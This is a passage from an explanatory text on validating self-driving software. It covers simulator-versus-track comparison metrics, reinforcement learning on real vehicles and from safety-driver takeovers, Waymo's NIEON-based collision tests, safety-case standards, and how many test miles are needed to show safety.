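Direct comparison is the best way to measure the gap. A developer recreates the scene with the van on a closed track, using a dummy cyclist on a motorised platform, and runs the same software through it on the track and in the simulator. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used simulation to choose the track tests. The team wrote scenarios and safety requirements in a form a computer could check, searched for informative cases in simulation, and ran selected ones with a real autonomous vehicle. This uses limited track time on the cases most likely to reveal a problem.

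The developer then compares the car's position *p* at each of *T* moments:

*e* = √[(1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p*_real(*t*) − *p*_sim(*t*)‖²]

An average error of 30 centimetres may not matter on an empty street but could determine whether the car touches a cyclist. The developer should therefore also compare the smallest gap to the cyclist, the moment braking began, and whether the run succeeded, in the simulator and on the track. Each scenario needs several track runs. If these differ by 20 centimetres, the simulator should not be expected to match any one of them more closely than that.

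Success rates alone provide little information about rare failures. If a car completes all twenty of its test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Comparing the car's position and its distance from other traffic in the simulator and on the street gives more information from the same runs.

If the results disagree, engineers need to locate the error. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a survey, recommends comparing how well perception works on simulated and natural scenes, and comparing the effect of the same control actions in both worlds. Engineers can do the second by feeding the commands from the track run into the simulated car. If it ends up in a different place from the real car, the vehicle model is wrong. They can't use the track to check whether simulated people respond realistically, because a dummy cyclist follows a script. They need recordings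 from the street for that, and high realism scores on a benchmark aren't enough to establish this.

The last step is to check whether the simulator ranks several software versions as the road does. Pearson's correlation *r* is 1 if simulated and real results lie on a rising straight line, and Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the rankings. *SimFoundry* (2026), a study of simulated robot testing, also uses the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are:

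MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*|, counting only pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order

Here *xᵢ* is the real success rate of version *i*, and a version adds zero if the simulator ranks it correctly against every other version. Suppose three versions succeed in 95%, 90% and 70% of real runs. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is 0.033, and if it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is 0.133. The second mistake is four times as serious because it could lead a developer to release a much worse version.

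A simulator that ranks software versions correctly can still be wrong about the absolute level of risk. For example, if it produced half the real number of collisions for every version, its ranking would be perfect.

### Published comparisons with real driving

There is little data from full-size cars. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese carmaker's simulator, compares six versions of a driving policy. The simulator and the road tests ranked the versions in the same order for two kinds of failure, hazardous lane changes and late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84 respectively, presumably negative because higher simulator scores went with fewer failures on the road.

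With only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation with a strength of 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98, by the standard approximation. The report offers the two failures as examples, so the simulator could be less reliable for other kinds of failure. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that built the simulator.

*DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) also compared how policies performed in simulation and in reality, using a small ground robot and a simulator reconstructed from images. Policies that succeeded less than 60% of the time in simulation consistently failed in reality, and those that did better in simulation also did better in reality. But a high score in simulation did not guarantee real success. This suggests that a simulator is more useful for ruling out bad policies than for deciding which ones to approve.

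*Sim2Val* (2025) compares individual events instead of software versions. The researchers took intersections, bends and stops from road tests, replayed the first two seconds of each, and simulated the next eight. They report high correlation between road and simulator results on measures such as distance from the middle of the lane.

They use that correlation to get more from a limited number of road tests. Let *F* be the road result and *G* the simulated one. A developer has both for *n* events and simulations alone for a much larger set of *N*. The improved estimate of the average road result is

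*F̄ₙ* − β(*Ḡₙ* − *Ḡ_N*)

where the bars mean averages and β depends on how strongly *F* and *G* move together. If the *n* events happened to be easy ones, their simulated results will also be better than average, and the formula corrects for that. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount does no harm, because the error cancels. The *n* events must be a fair sample of the larger set, however.

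How much simulation can improve the estimate depends on the squared correlation. This was 0.568 at intersections in separate experiments, which used nuPlan scores rather than road tests. At that value, unlimited simulation would reduce the variance of the estimate by 57%, the same reduction as running 2.3 times as many tests, but real driving would still be needed.

Open-loop scores are a weaker substitute. The 2018 image-translation system's scores on several standard open-loop measures did not predict how well it drove on the road. *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2019) found that policies whose steering was closer to a human's on recordings drove more of the route by themselves, but describes the evidence as statistically weak. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests that the usual measures fail because they give too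 little weight to difficult moments. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain raised the correlation with closed-loop results in CARLA by 13%.

The choice of measure matters. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant link between a system's distance from recorded paths and its closed-loop score. Scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines several aspects of driving, had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results for eight systems, but the system that ranked third on NAVSIM came fifth in the closed-loop test. That test was also a simulation, so the correlation doesn't show how well NAVSIM predicts driving on a real street.

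### How training magnifies a simulator's errors

A simulator can be accurate enough to test one policy and still be unsafe for training another. Write the simulated reward of a policy π as

*J*_sim(π) = *J*_real(π) + *e*(π)

where *e* is the simulator's error for that policy. When a developer tests a fixed policy, *e* makes the score too high or too low. During RL, the training program keeps changing the policy to raise *J*_sim, and it makes no difference to the program whether the gain comes from better driving or from a larger error. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes this as overfitting to the simulator and warns that small modelling errors can have drastic effects on the road.

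In the van example, simulated oncoming drivers might always yield when the car pulls into a tight gap, while real drivers yield only 70% of the time. If a cautious policy cloned from human driving enters a tight gap on one pass in 1,000, conflicts would occur on 0.03% of real passes but would not show up in the simulator. That is too rare for most track tests to reveal.

If that policy is then trained by RL in the same simulator, it learns to use tight gaps whenever it can, perhaps on 40% of passes, because they save time and never seem to cause a collision. On the street, 12% of its passes would lead to a conflict. The same fault in the simulator would have 400 times the effect. More tests in that simulator would not expose the problem, because the simulated drivers always yield. The Waymax policy that collided far more often once other cars stopped giving way had probably learned something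 similar.

A simulator's validation applies only to the policies used in the validation and to others that drive in much the same way. After RL, developers need to repeat the comparison between the simulator and the test track with the new policy, especially in situations it now enters more often. They can also test the policy in a second simulator whose traffic model has different faults, and investigate any manoeuvre that works in only one of the two. During training, a KL penalty helps by keeping the policy close to human driving, for which developers have the most recordings to check the simulator against.

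## Learning on real cars and from drivers' corrections

Training on a real car would avoid the simulator's errors, because the policy would deal with real brakes, light and people. A few research groups have done this with small or slow vehicles. Their experiments help explain why robotaxi developers train policies on drivers' takeovers instead of putting policies in early training into city traffic.

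### Trial and error on physical vehicles

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They describe this as the first use of RL with a deep neural network on a full-sized car. The policy started with random parameters. It received images from one forward-facing camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed.

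The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so the total reward reflected how far the car travelled before then. The driver then steered the car back to the middle of the lane while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

A random policy covered 7 metres per takeover, and one that drove straight ahead covered 23. After 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training, a policy that learned directly from the images needed one takeover in its test. Another version, which first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, needed none after 11 episodes and 15 minutes. It had travelled 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road. The researchers had already used a simulator to choose the training settings, which probably saved a lot of time on the road.

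The car learned nothing about traffic, because whenever another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver cancelled the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state.

Kendall and colleagues also point out that the training signal weakens as the policy improves, because takeovers become rarer. Suppose a city car averages 10 mph and needs one takeover every 10,000 miles. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36 million decisions between takeovers, and the training algorithm has to identify which of them caused the next takeover.

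Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, replaced the safety driver with software. They trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on an empty track at 2 metres a second. Before training, a program listed the car's possible positions and headings on a map of the track. It then repeatedly removed those from which every steering choice led off the list:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = {*x* in *K*ᵢ : *F*(*x*) ∩ *K*ᵢ ≠ ∅}

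Here *K*ᵢ is the list of states left after *i* rounds, and *F*(*x*) is the set of states the car can reach from *x* in one step. Once a round removes no states, every state still on the list has at least one safe next step.

During training, the supervising software predicted the result of each action. If an action would lead to a state that wasn't on the list, the software blocked it and steered towards the middle of the track. The policy lost a point each time and received no other reward. After about 800 steps, or two laps, the policy could drive without the supervisor. Training took ten minutes, including stops for computation.

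The policy trained on a real vehicle completed a real lap in 32.5 seconds, while one trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator took 35.5. But it was also 1.7 seconds faster when both drove in the simulator, so much of its advantage probably came from the training method rather than from learning on a real vehicle. The supervisor could also rely on a list of safe positions because the walls never move, but nobody can prepare such a list for a street where a pedestrian may step out from behind a double-parked van.

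Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Their method, H-DSAC, learns from the supervising driver's takeovers instead of a conventional reward. When the driver takes over, it assigns a value of 1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action the policy had chosen. It then spreads these values to moments without a takeover, so the policy also learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers.

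At first the vehicle moved almost at random, and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it was driving straight, although its speed still fluctuated. At about 50,000 steps the researchers added more complex scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply before falling again by 60,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, about 2.2 hours of driving, the vehicle could complete the route by itself.

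The takeover rate was low just before the rise at 50,000 steps because the scenes were easy. A similarly low rate could mislead anyone training in a dense city, which keeps producing new kinds of scene for much longer than a campus does. The vehicle also drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection, but the paper gives no success rate for these road tests.

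In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the same group, cloned a policy from 24 human driving demonstrations and then refined it by RL on a ground vehicle. A safety filter predicted the vehicle's path and replaced any action that would take it too close to an obstacle. On a corner that was in neither the demonstrations nor the RL training, the refined policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, the cloned policy in 11, and a conventional controller in 17. The researchers had set out the obstacles, so the vehicle didn't have to predict what anyone would do.

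| Study | Road | Speed | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | 250 m of private road | Up to 10 km/h | None |
| Evans and colleagues | Mapped track, one-tenth-scale car | 7 km/h | None |
| Li and colleagues (H-DSAC) | Campus roads | Not stated | Pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | Obstacle courses | Not stated | None |

### Why beginners don't practise among the public

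When a self-driving car tries out actions in traffic to learn from the results, the safety driver has agreed to the experiment, but nearby cyclists have not, and they have no way of knowing it is happening.

Ordinary RL also causes many collisions during training. In the simulator tests of H-DSAC, a policy trained with SAC received about 7,900 penalty points in a million steps, one for each collision. A policy trained with PPO received about 45,000 in the same number of steps. A million steps is only 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second. With human supervision, the total was 32 points in 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of SAC's rate, but that would still be unacceptable on a public street.

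Waymo's 4,000 cars could complete NOMAD's billion training steps in about seven hours, but no company could accept the collisions that would happen during training.

Starting with a competent policy makes collisions much rarer, but then there is little to learn from. Suppose a developer wants to find out by experience how much room to leave when passing a cyclist. Let the collision risk be 2 in 100,000 at one distance and 1 in 100,000 at a slightly larger one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of passes needed at each distance is about

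*n* = 7.84(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 2.4 million

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The fleet would hit about 70 cyclists in the process.

Existing recordings don't fill this gap. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that almost all the encounters in them ended safely. A world model trained on them gets hardly any examples of close calls that ended badly. The researchers therefore staged pedestrian crossings under controlled conditions to collect real sensor data from dangerous situations.

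Developers can also do the trial and error in simulation and use the street only to test the result. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained by self-play in scenes taken from driving logs, without copying human driving. The training included recorded errors from the cars' perception software. The policy then drove a car on a crowded urban road, but the evidence is a demonstration video, which doesn't show how often the policy fails.

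### Rebuilding takeovers for reinforcement learning

Drivers usually take over before any harm is done, and each takeover identifies a situation that the driver thought the policy was handling badly. As in DAgger, the correction applies to a situation that the policy got into by itself.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers as starting points for reinforcement learning. Its method, TakeVLA, improves a vision-language-action model. The model takes in a camera image and instructions, then outputs a short sentence about what to do and why, followed by a path and speed.

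The model first drives in CARLA while a rule-based expert program runs alongside. The expert has perfect information about the simulated world. It takes over for 2.5 seconds if the model fails to slow down within half a second of when the expert would, if a collision is less than a second away, or if the car is stuck because it missed chances to change lanes.

The researchers then rewrite the text that goes with each takeover. For example, "Decelerate to stay behind" becomes an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They attach similar warnings to the second before the takeover so the model learns to respond earlier. Because the expert wasn't driving during that second, the model has no correct action to copy and learns only from the text.

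Next, they fine-tune the model on a mixture of takeover data and its original training data. Of the shares they tried, 20% takeover data worked best. Using takeover data alone worked worst, probably because the model lost some of its ordinary driving skill.

The RL stage rebuilds each takeover scene as a set of moving boxes and simulates the next two seconds. The model produces eight candidate responses. Each loses points for its distance from the expert's path and 30 points for every step in which it overlaps another road user. The training program compares the eight totals:

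*Aⱼ* = (*Rⱼ* − mean of *R*)/(standard deviation of *R*)

Suppose seven responses to the double-parked van score −2 and one clips the cyclist and scores −32. The advantage is 0.38 for each safe response and −2.65 for the collision, so the update makes the collision much less likely. If all eight scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the scene. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

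After three rounds of collecting takeovers and retraining, the success rate, meaning the share of test routes completed without a violation, rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision, which is how long the car has before it would hit something ahead, rose by 12%. RL contributed little to these gains. In the first round, takeover data alone raised the success rate from 64.8% to 68.5%. Adding RL to the full fine-tuning recipe raised it from 68.35% to 68.81%, or about one route out of 220.

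All of these tests took place in the CARLA simulator. In the RL stage, the other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the model's new responses. The expert had a defined reason for every intervention, whereas human drivers often intervene without one.

### Early, late and needless takeovers

A cautious safety driver may take over as soon as the car moves to pass a van, before anyone can tell whether it would have left enough room for a cyclist. If training treats this takeover as a failure, the policy may learn not to pass vans at all. Another driver may brake a second too late, and a policy that copies the recording will learn to brake late too. Drivers also take over because they want a different route or are impatient.

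Even a small rate of needless takeovers can swamp the useful ones. Let *f* be the share of passes in which the policy would really have failed, *s* the chance that the driver takes over in those cases, and *n* the chance of a takeover in the rest. The share of takeovers that prevented a real failure is

*sf*/[*sf* + *n*(1 − *f*)]

If the policy would fail once in 1,000 passes, and the driver takes over in 99% of those cases but also in 1% of the others, the policy would have failed in 9% of takeovers. If the policy improves until it would fail once in 10,000 passes, that share falls to 1%. Takeovers therefore become rarer as the policy improves, and also less informative unless drivers become more selective.

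*DRARL* (2025) tries to sort takeovers by cause before using them for reinforcement learning. For each nearby road user, it generates 1,000 possible future positions and checks whether the real movement was unusual. In one example, it traced a takeover to the moment a pedestrian sped up. It correctly identified 92.5% of frames from casual takeovers and 94.7% of frames from takeovers in which the policy had not failed.

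### Learning from imperfect corrections

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers from production cars driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai under the supervision of a driver or safety tester. Each car saves the 30 seconds before and after a takeover, and the researchers collected 11,162 usable recordings. In the raw logs, navigation caused 36% of takeovers, lane changes 34% and obstacle avoidance 22%.

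For each moment before a takeover, the method lists paths the car could have taken. Five come from moving the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Another 128 are the system's own 32 planned paths and three random variations of each. One of the shifted paths may be better timed if the driver braked late, and one of the system's own paths may be best if the driver intervened needlessly.

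A separate network then learns to score the paths. In normal driving and after a takeover, it learns to favour the path closest to the one the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, the training lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the others. This treats the takeover as evidence that the recorded path was poor, without labelling any particular alternative as right.

Finally, the researchers retrain the part of the driving system that plans and selects paths. For the six seconds before a takeover, they replace the recorded path with the best-scoring one, but only if its score is clearly higher. They replaced about a third of the recorded paths this way. When they replaced paths more freely, the system did slightly worse.

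Training happens on stored logs after the cars have driven, and it isn't reinforcement learning. The company could then send the new version to the cars. The researchers tested on held-out takeover scenes, which they reconstructed with a form of Gaussian splatting that includes movement.

| Version | All scenes | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
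| Original system | 70.9% | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Copying the drivers' corrections | 75.3% | 38.8% | 63.8% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 81.6% | 51.0% | 72.3% |

The middle column covers scenes like the one with the double-parked van. Copying the drivers didn't help in these scenes, but the new method raised the number of successes from 20 to 25 out of 49. The sample is small, and even the improved system failed in nearly half of the scenes.

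The original system passed 71% of scenes where a driver had taken over. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary. The test also checked mainly for collisions and valid output, so a car could pass even if it took the wrong turn or alarmed the driver. Other traffic followed its recorded movements, which were reactions to the original drive.

Ren and colleagues did not test the retrained system on roads. They mention another 2026 method, World Engine, which generates dangerous scenes from fleet logs for further training and reportedly led to improvements in road tests.

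### Running new software silently

A company can also test new software on real streets without letting it drive. The new version runs in the background and receives the same sensor data as the active system, but its outputs don't reach the steering or brakes. The car records cases where the new version would have acted differently.

Tesla calls this shadow mode. In reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in the late 2010s, it said that it ran features this way on customers' cars to compare them with its existing driver-assistance software and with human driving. At a company event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave the example of predicting when another car would cut in. Tesla trained a network on recorded cut-ins, ran it silently on customers' cars, collected its errors and retrained it before letting it influence the driving. These are Tesla's own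 accounts, not independent measurements of how well the method works.

Silent testing suits predictions like this because the recording soon shows whether the other car cut in. It is much less informative about a sequence of driving decisions because it is an open-loop test on live data. As in replay, the new software's choices don't affect what happens next. If the software would brake for the van but the driver keeps a steady speed, the cameras soon record a scene that the software would never have reached.

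A disagreement also doesn't show which choice was better. The driver may have been careless, or the new software may have been too timid. Developers can rerun the scene in a simulator with the new software in control, but the answer depends on how realistically the simulated traffic responds.

### Whether driverless miles have a substitute

Waymo claims that nothing can replace fully autonomous miles, because "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over" some situations. It also calls trying to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one "a false summit".

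Some faults could plausibly stay hidden while a safety driver is in the car. The driver may wave a pedestrian across or answer a police officer, and the log may not show that the software needed help. An empty car also has nobody to move it when it gets stuck, and people may behave differently around it. But Waymo gives no data on how many faults came to light only after it removed the driver. It also has a commercial interest in the claim, because if it is true, the supervised miles of rivals such as Tesla are worth less.

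The claim can't be literally true of a company's first driverless trip, because everything the company knows by then comes from supervised driving, closed courses and simulation. The results from Ren and colleagues also suggest that supervised driving can teach a system a good deal, at least as measured in simulation. It is less clear whether supervised driving can reveal the faults that remain.

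Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 driverless miles, and a safety driver's presence hides it nine times out of ten. It would then appear once in a million supervised miles. In Waymo's 2.7 million supervised miles in San Francisco, it would appear 2.7 times on average, with a 7% chance of not appearing at all. Supervised driving could therefore still substitute for driverless driving in finding this fault, but it would take ten times as many miles. Waymo's claim holds only for faults that a safety driver hides every time and that simulation also misses.

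Waymo could test this with its own records. For each fault it corrected after removing the drivers, engineers could search the earlier supervised logs and simulations for signs of that fault. Waymo could also use supervised driving and simulation to predict the rate of collisions and stranded cars in a new city, then publish the prediction before the first driverless trip there. If such predictions proved accurate in several cities, the argument that engineers can learn some things only from driverless miles would be much weaker.

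A rival could also provide evidence by matching Waymo's safety record on similar streets with far fewer driverless miles. This would take time to establish, because an event that happens once in a million miles would be expected only about four times in the 3.6 million miles Tesla's counter showed in late October 2026.

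## Safety checks before the human driver is removed

Before a company removes its first safety driver in a city, it has to argue that the car can drive safely without one, using results from test tracks, simulation and supervised driving. In California, state agencies also have to approve the removal.

### From the test track to paying passengers

Developers usually begin on a closed course, then drive on public roads with a safety driver, then run driverless trips for employees, and then open the service to the public. The table shows what each stage requires in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. The mileage figures, from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), are for cars. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles.

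| Stage | What the company needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | Trained staff and a test plan | The company |
| Public roads with a safety driver | A testing permit | The DMV |
| Driverless trips for employees | 50,000 supervised test miles, a safety case and a driverless testing permit | The company, then the DMV |
| Paid public service | 50,000 driverless test miles, a safety case, a deployment permit and authority to carry paying passengers | The company, then the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission |

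Testing on a closed course needs no permit because the state's rules cover only public roads. Engineers can stage conflicts there that would be reckless in traffic. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this. The team first rehearses with only one vehicle or person moving at a time. It marks the last point at which the responding vehicle can brake and a line that the other participants must not cross. If a scene is too dangerous for people, the team uses mannequins instead.

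The DMV used to require companies to report every takeover on public roads, and outsiders relied on these counts to compare companies. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares a leading takeover rate of 2 per 100,000 miles in 2021 with a human crash rate of 0.19 per 100,000 miles, and concludes that self-driving cars were still much less safe than human drivers. This comparison understates the cars' safety, because many takeovers are precautions that prevent no crash.

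The California DMV dropped these takeover reports in 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a system failure. The new reports should be more informative, but each company has to judge which takeovers qualify.

Waymo also uses simulation to estimate what would have happened without each takeover by the safety driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports both real collisions and those that simulation predicted. Including the predicted collisions makes supervised miles far more useful as evidence, provided that the simulated traffic reacts realistically.

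Companies choose whether to begin with an employees-only stage, as Waymo did when it started driverless trips in San Francisco in 2022. The state classes these trips as driverless testing, and a January 2026 draft of the rules, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), also allows members of the public to ride in test cars if they pay nothing. Carrying only employees protects passengers who might not understand the risk, but it doesn't reduce the danger to cyclists near the car.

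### Testing the car against a model driver

Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover one kind of danger, in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. Waymo compares the car with a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. No human performs at this level all the time, because every real driver looks away sometimes.

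Each test puts Waymo's software and NIEON into the same simulated conflict. NIEON's reaction time is

*t* = *a* + *bR*

where *R* is the time the surprising event takes to unfold, and *a* and *b* come from recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road. NIEON therefore reacts faster to a pedestrian who leaps out than to one who drifts into the road. The test program tries three responses for NIEON (braking only, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this makes the benchmark harder to beat.

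Waymo can make NIEON stricter by lowering *a*, and small changes matter. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the double-parked van 15 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 25 mph and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds stops half a metre short of her, but one who reacts in 0.6 seconds hits her at about 3 metres a second. If NIEON had the slower reaction, Waymo's car could also hit her and still match the benchmark. Waymo gives NIEON a faster reaction for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but Kusano and colleagues don't report either value.

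The program counts collisions and serious injury events. A collision between vehicles is a serious injury event if the predicted chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. To pass, the car has to do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in every group of similar scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across its path. It also has to do so for all vehicle conflicts together, and separately for all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts together, so good results with cars can't offset poor results with cyclists. Within a group, though, the car can fail scenarios that NIEON passes if it does well enough on others in the group.

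To prepare for driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo started with test scenarios from its suburban service around Chandler, Arizona, then used driving data to find out what the denser streets would add. Its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the two dense areas as in Chandler. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, and scooter and skateboard riders passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often in the two dense areas. Waymo added scenarios such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerving out of a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

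Engineers recorded most of these scenes on a test track, then altered the positions or speeds in software to make the conflicts more urgent. They generated artificial sensor data for scenes they couldn't stage, such as those with light rail trains. They avoided filling the set with scenarios that NIEON always passes or always fails, because these can't separate a good driver from a poor one. To check a group of scenarios, they varied NIEON's reaction time and added more scenarios if its failure rate didn't change significantly.

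The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo's software met the standard for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts for the software or for NIEON, so readers can't tell by how much the software passed.

Waymo published a check of whether its scenario set was complete, based on 419 cases from supervised driving in which another road user caused a conflict and simulation predicted a collision if the safety driver had not taken over. The set had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle had pulled out of a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers hadn't anticipated. Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing cases and concluded that most conflicts were already in the set. But Waymo had years of experience by then, so missing a quarter of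 the cases is a strong reason to keep safety drivers in the cars until new kinds of conflict become rare.

Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software, and requires the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. The track tests work only with soft dummies that the car can hit safely, so they can't directly check the simulated crashes between vehicles, which make up the other 52% of the set.

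Passing the scenario tests doesn't establish a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the street. The tests also leave out broken sensors and conflicts that the car itself starts. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) presents the tests as one of several programmes Waymo uses before a release. Others include hazard analysis, hardware tests, and simulated deployments, in which new software drives through large numbers of recorded miles.

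### The safety case and its standards

Engineers use these results in a safety case, which is the argument for removing the driver. Its main claim is usually that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They divide this into smaller claims, such as "the car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind double-parked vehicles". Evidence for that claim might include the relevant collision avoidance tests and recordings of real encounters.

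*Risk Management Core* (2023) divides the argument in a safety case into a primary argument for why the evidence supports the claim and a confidence argument for why the evidence should be trusted. One reason to trust simulation results, for example, is that the simulator predicted at least as many collisions as occurred in track tests. Without a confidence argument, a safety case could rest on a thousand passed tests in an unreliable simulator.

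"Unreasonable risk" has no fixed numerical value. ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, defines it as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral views. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), California's rules use the term without defining it. A company therefore has to choose its own limit and defend it.

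Other standards say more about how to build the argument:

- **ISO 21448** deals with dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software mistakes a person's legs below the van's open door for a shadow. The standard asks developers to test as many known hazardous scenarios as possible and to search for unknown ones. When Waymo added the 106 missing conflicts, it was turning unknown scenarios into known ones.
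- **ISO 34502** explains how to find and test critical scenarios. It offers two ways to set a pass mark, which are a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour and a comparison with a competent, careful driver. A maximum rate limits the total risk but can hide a weakness in one kind of scene. A reference driver can expose that weakness but doesn't give the total. Waymo draws on both approaches by comparing its car with NIEON in groups of scenarios.
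- **UL 4600**, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole, including maintenance and operations. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address or explain away, and it calls for an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate.

A company can follow all of these standards and still release an unsafe car if its evidence is poor or its limit is too generous. The standards are useful mainly because they make gaps in the argument easier to find.

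### What test miles can prove

The most direct evidence of safety would be a low death rate on the road, but deaths are so rare that a company can't measure this rate in testing. Suppose that deaths happen independently at a steady rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

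e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far a company's cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover it. Waymo's fleet now covers it in about 16 months, but only because it already has thousands of cars in driverless service. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

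Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. After one death, the upper limit on the death rate rises from 3/*n* to 4.74/*n*, where *n* is the number of miles driven, and the company needs 435 million miles to show that its cars are no more dangerous than human drivers. After two deaths, it needs 578 million. A single death doesn't show that the cars are more dangerous.

A safe car could easily fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of passing. The chance rises to 22% for a car with half the human death rate and 74% for one with a tenth of the human rate.

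Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ a rate 20% lower. The approximate distance needed to detect the difference is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)²λ₁/(λ₀ − λ₁)² ≈ 11 billion miles

A value of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 54 years to drive the required distance.

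The software would change many times before then, and strictly speaking, a clean record applies only to the version that drove those miles. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the upper limit on each version's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. To count the miles from older versions, engineers need simulation and scenario tests to argue that the new version is at least as safe in every situation that matters.

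Ordinary crashes provide evidence sooner than fatal ones. At the human rate that Feng and colleagues cite, about 1.9 crashes per million miles, a company needs 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its cars crash no more often than human drivers. But a car that avoids minor crashes could still be more likely to cause a fatal one, so a low crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths.

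By the same calculation, California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is weak evidence of safety. A car that covers that distance without a crash could still have a crash rate up to 32 times the human rate, at 95% confidence. An average human driver would have a 91% chance of doing the same, and a fleet of 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish in ten days. The requirement can expose a grossly unsafe system and prevent a company from skipping a stage, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

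Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that this is unrealistic because nobody would put a car on the road without reasons to think it safe. He and his colleagues calculate how much the miles add to that earlier confidence.

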